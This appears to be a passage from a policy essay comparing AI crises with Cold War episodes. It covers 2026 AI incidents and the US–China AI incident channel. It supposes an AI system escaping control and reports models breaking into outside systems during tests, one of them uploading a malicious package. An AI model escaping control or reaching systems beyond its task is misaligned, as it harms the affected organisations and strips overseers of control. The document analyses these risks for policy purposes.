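The escape is more like the Goldsboro accident or the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 than the missile crisis. Technical staff would know how close it had been, while political leaders might first hear about it in a briefing after the danger had passed. The developer would have good commercial reasons to blame a faulty test. As in the experiments on near-misses, many people would probably conclude that the safeguards had worked, since the engineers had stopped the system in time.

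The American government would also have no one it could bargain with as it did with Khrushchev, who could accept terms and give orders. It could hardly rely on a promise from the escaped system. Even after the engineers had finished searching, no one could be sure that they had found every copy, and the developer would still have the original.

Such an event could still lead to useful measures. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for emergency plans for this kind of case, and an actual escape would make them much easier to justify. Governments might also require companies to report escapes or isolate their tests better. Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, these measures would require little sacrifice. A limit on building more capable systems would require much more, and the escape alone would probably not be enough to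 produce one.

The confrontation is much closer to 1962. Both leaders would fear for their countries, know what a war between nuclear powers could do, and have decisions to make while the danger lasted. But that fear comes from nuclear weapons, so it might make them more careful about fighting each other without making them more careful about AI.

An AI crisis would be much harder to resolve than the one in 1962. Kennedy had almost a week to think before he told Khrushchev that he knew about the missiles, but a president facing a rapidly improving AI system might have less time. American officials would have no photograph of the system's abilities, and they could be badly wrong about them, as they were about Soviet missiles in 1960. If China announced a halt, the United States could not easily check whether the work had moved to another building. A president who thought that waiting meant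 certain defeat might attack.

In a small survey experiment, about 40 Americans imagined themselves as president after a Chinese AI breakthrough and decided whether to authorise a preemptive strike. Ninety per cent of the conservatives authorised one, compared with 20 per cent of the liberals. Yet both groups strongly favoured international cooperation on AI, so support for cooperation in principle may not stop people from choosing force in a crisis. The sample is far too small to trust the exact figures, and nobody in it faced real consequences.

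If the two governments did reach a settlement, they might show crisis restraint by setting up better communications and avoiding direct challenges to each other's laboratories. Arms restraint would be less likely, because the government that had been behind would have learned how dangerous that was, as Soviet leaders seem to have done after Cuba.

The escape would give both governments a common problem but give their leaders little reason to be afraid, while the confrontation would make the leaders afraid mostly of each other. A mixture of the two would be more likely to lead to limits on AI. Suppose an escaped system damaged power grids in both countries, each government at first suspected the other of an attack, and investigators then traced the damage to the AI system quickly enough to prevent a war. Both leaders would have felt the danger, and neither could treat it as only the other's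 fault. But this outcome would depend on neither government retaliating by mistake before the cause was known, and the two would still have to work out what to limit and how to check it.

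## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

In 2026, AI models made by American companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and a false intelligence report written with a chatbot's help nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. That month Siobhan Kennedy of Britain's Channel 4 News drew a comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis.

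The 1963 hotline and the US–China incident channel were both direct links that the two leading powers agreed on within months of alarming events. The leaders who agreed to the hotline had been frightened themselves, but in 2026 the most frightened people seem to have worked for AI companies.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was the first to attract attention. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that OpenAI's models got into a rival company's servers while working on a task engineers had set. By 23 July, Politico was reporting both alarm over an OpenAI hack and a bill in the House of Representatives to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

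In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government health database. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The New York Times covered the case on 23 September, about three months later.

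Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, another leading AI company, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

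These break-ins really happened, so they were not near-misses in the ordinary sense, though nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. Anyone who doubts that a more capable model could cause a catastrophe can see the break-ins as badly run tests.

### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), that an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East had circulated through the US military that spring, during the American war with Iran. The report identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials worked out that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the material, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China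 ship* (2026).

One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Even so, this was the clearest near-miss of the year, because two nuclear powers came close to a confrontation over a mistake that officials caught late.

It also has little to do with the fear that AI will escape human control. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and people believed it long enough to plan a military operation. Biddle complains that the story got far less attention than speculation about human extinction.

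| Incident | When it happened | When those responsible noticed | When the public learned | Who was alarmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models in a rival company's servers | Unclear | Unclear | By 23 July | Members of Congress and AI researchers |
| OpenAI model in the Australian health statistics service | June | Unclear | By 23 September | Diplomats at the United Nations that week, about rogue AI in general |
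| Four Anthropic cases | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September | AI researchers, including some at Anthropic |
| American plan to board a Chinese ship | Spring | Before the boarding | 18 September | Military officials, first about the ship and then about the report |

### Who was afraid

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that Anthropic also called for slower AI progress and that the heads of other AI companies backed the idea.

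Like the biologists of 1974, these researchers feared their own experiments. The biologists stopped the work before arguing about the rules, but the AI companies kept competing.

President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes. President Xi Jinping was more cautious and said the technology must develop under human control. Michael Cohen's model requires leaders to expect a disaster within days, and neither man seems to have expected one. Trump may have known about the ship before CNN reported it, but there is no public evidence that it frightened him.

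### What the two governments agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted each government to tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue.

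The White House announced the result late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026", and the countries would also have "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

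China published its version the next day. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November 2026. The seventh of the eight items said the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

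*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". More seriously, neither government defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what sort of notice they would give each other.

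The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese spokesman said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

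Bessent gave the fullest public account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in charge. They were also setting up a direct way to alert each other quickly to serious incidents.

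A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what either should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### November in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, in a meeting that lasted about an hour. But neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a separate session between officials.

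Accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent claimed more specifically that the two presidents agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's version, Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of a military agreement.

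If Bessent is right, this is the closest the two countries came in 2026 to a limit on AI. It is weak because neither government has published a text and neither can easily check how the other's armed forces make decisions. It also had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The rule also would not have prevented the mistake about the Chinese ship, because people were involved throughout. An analyst passed on the chatbot's error, and officers planned an operation because of it. Other officials then caught the mistake, so human involvement helped, but mainly because someone checked the evidence.

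### Voluntary commitments, bills and a British proposal

The White House has asked more of American companies than of China, but the companies' commitments are voluntary. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

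Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to keep quiet about a break-in. How much they help will depend on what the companies let them see and whether they can publish it. Al-Sayed considers American oversight very light, and points out that some of the year's incidents became known only because the companies reported them.

Some members of Congress want much more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. The bill has not become law, and Trump opposes strong regulation of AI.

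On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Even if the major powers refuse to sign, a finished draft could be useful after a worse incident, as earlier drafts were in 1963 and after Chernobyl.

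### The channel and the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The two agreements are alike in some ways, but the hotline was much more complete when the governments announced it.

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | A crisis in which both leaders feared war | A planned summit, after several break-ins and a military near-miss |
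| Speed | Almost eight months from the end of the crisis to an agreement, and ten to a working link | Five days from Bessent's proposal to an announcement, with no published starting date |
| Purpose | Messages between leaders in any emergency | Notice of serious AI incidents |
| Users | Heads of government, through trained operators | Not announced |
| Technical details | Circuits, machines, encoding and languages | Not announced |
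| What it limits | Nothing | Nothing |

The United States and China agreed faster because they agreed on less and left the technical details for later.

Critics are right that the AI channel has no threshold for when to use it. The hotline didn't have one either, but it hardly needed one, since a president in a military crisis knows it is a crisis. An AI alert would probably begin with a company engineer or a junior official who sees something strange and wonders whether to report it. If reporting is embarrassing and no rule requires it, that person has good reason to wait. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and the convention that followed Chernobyl are better precedents for this problem, because both specified what governments had to report.

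Al-Sayed compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which Washington and Moscow notified each other about their own missiles. Those governments owned the weapons and knew where they were, but a government may know nothing about an AI incident until a company reports it. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies.

That goes a little too far, because a government could still use the channel for incidents it did know about, including its own military's mistakes. But she identifies the main source of delay. In the Australian case, the public waited about three months to learn of a break-in. A faster line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that wait, and it would not have helped Australia much anyway, since the victim was neither the US nor the Chinese government.

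The channel would be most useful if an American company's AI system broke into something important in China, or a Chinese company's system did so in the United States. Al-Sayed worries that an AI agent could get into an adversary's critical infrastructure or systems connected with its nuclear forces, and that the adversary might see this as the start of a war. A quick warning that the intrusion was an accident could prevent a dangerous response.

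The victim would also have to believe the warning. A government that had just found a foreign AI system in its power grid might well suspect that the apology was part of the attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details. Even exchanges that seem trivial could help, because routine messages are what made the nuclear centres useful in September 2001.

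### Whether the incidents caused the agreement

The break-ins can't explain why the two countries decided to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That was about two months before the OpenAI hack made news. By 21 July they were planning talks for September, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

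The ship is a possible exception, because the military found the error in the spring, perhaps before the May summit. If so, American officials could have had a private reason to want better communication with Beijing, though no public evidence supports this.

The incidents better explain the channel. By the time Bessent proposed it in September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report from earlier that month that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. They also wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. CNN's story came out only two days before the proposal, too late to have inspired it, although officials may already have known about the ship. The report on the Australian break-in appeared three days after the proposal.

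Bessent's explanations are consistent with other motives. He talked about transparency and misunderstandings, and after Shenzhen he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may have been more worried about Chinese attacks than about accidents at American companies.

In July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the talks to Washington's fear that it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). This account flatters China, but it doesn't explain why the Americans would ask for an incident channel while refusing to discuss chips.

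The summit probably mattered more than the incidents. The two leaders had little else to announce, and the channel required them to give up almost nothing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a meeting without major breakthroughs. The incidents seem to have given the governments a suitable subject for an agreement at a summit they were holding anyway.

The evidence for a change of mind was stronger in 1963, because President Kennedy had dropped his earlier view that communications were not the problem. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November he favoured minimum guardrails, which was some movement, but he had not said what they were.

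### Whether a modest link can lead to more

Critics can fairly say that none of this has slowed AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of strong regulations to control AI, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Those restrictions may slow Chinese companies, but they are not arms restraint, because they hold back a rival rather than the country imposing them.

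Defenders of the channel can answer that modest steps also came first in 1963, when the hotline agreement preceded the test ban by six weeks. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make relations more stable over the long term. It is also early to judge the channel. Ten weeks after the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged letters and a working paper but agreed on nothing new.

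But those letters were about a test ban, and a draft treaty was already under discussion before anyone agreed on the hotline. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable draft on AI, and the American government rejects the idea of international controls. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but getting the two countries to limit what they build would probably take something else.

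Trump and Xi have another chance to fill in the details in mid-December, when they plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.
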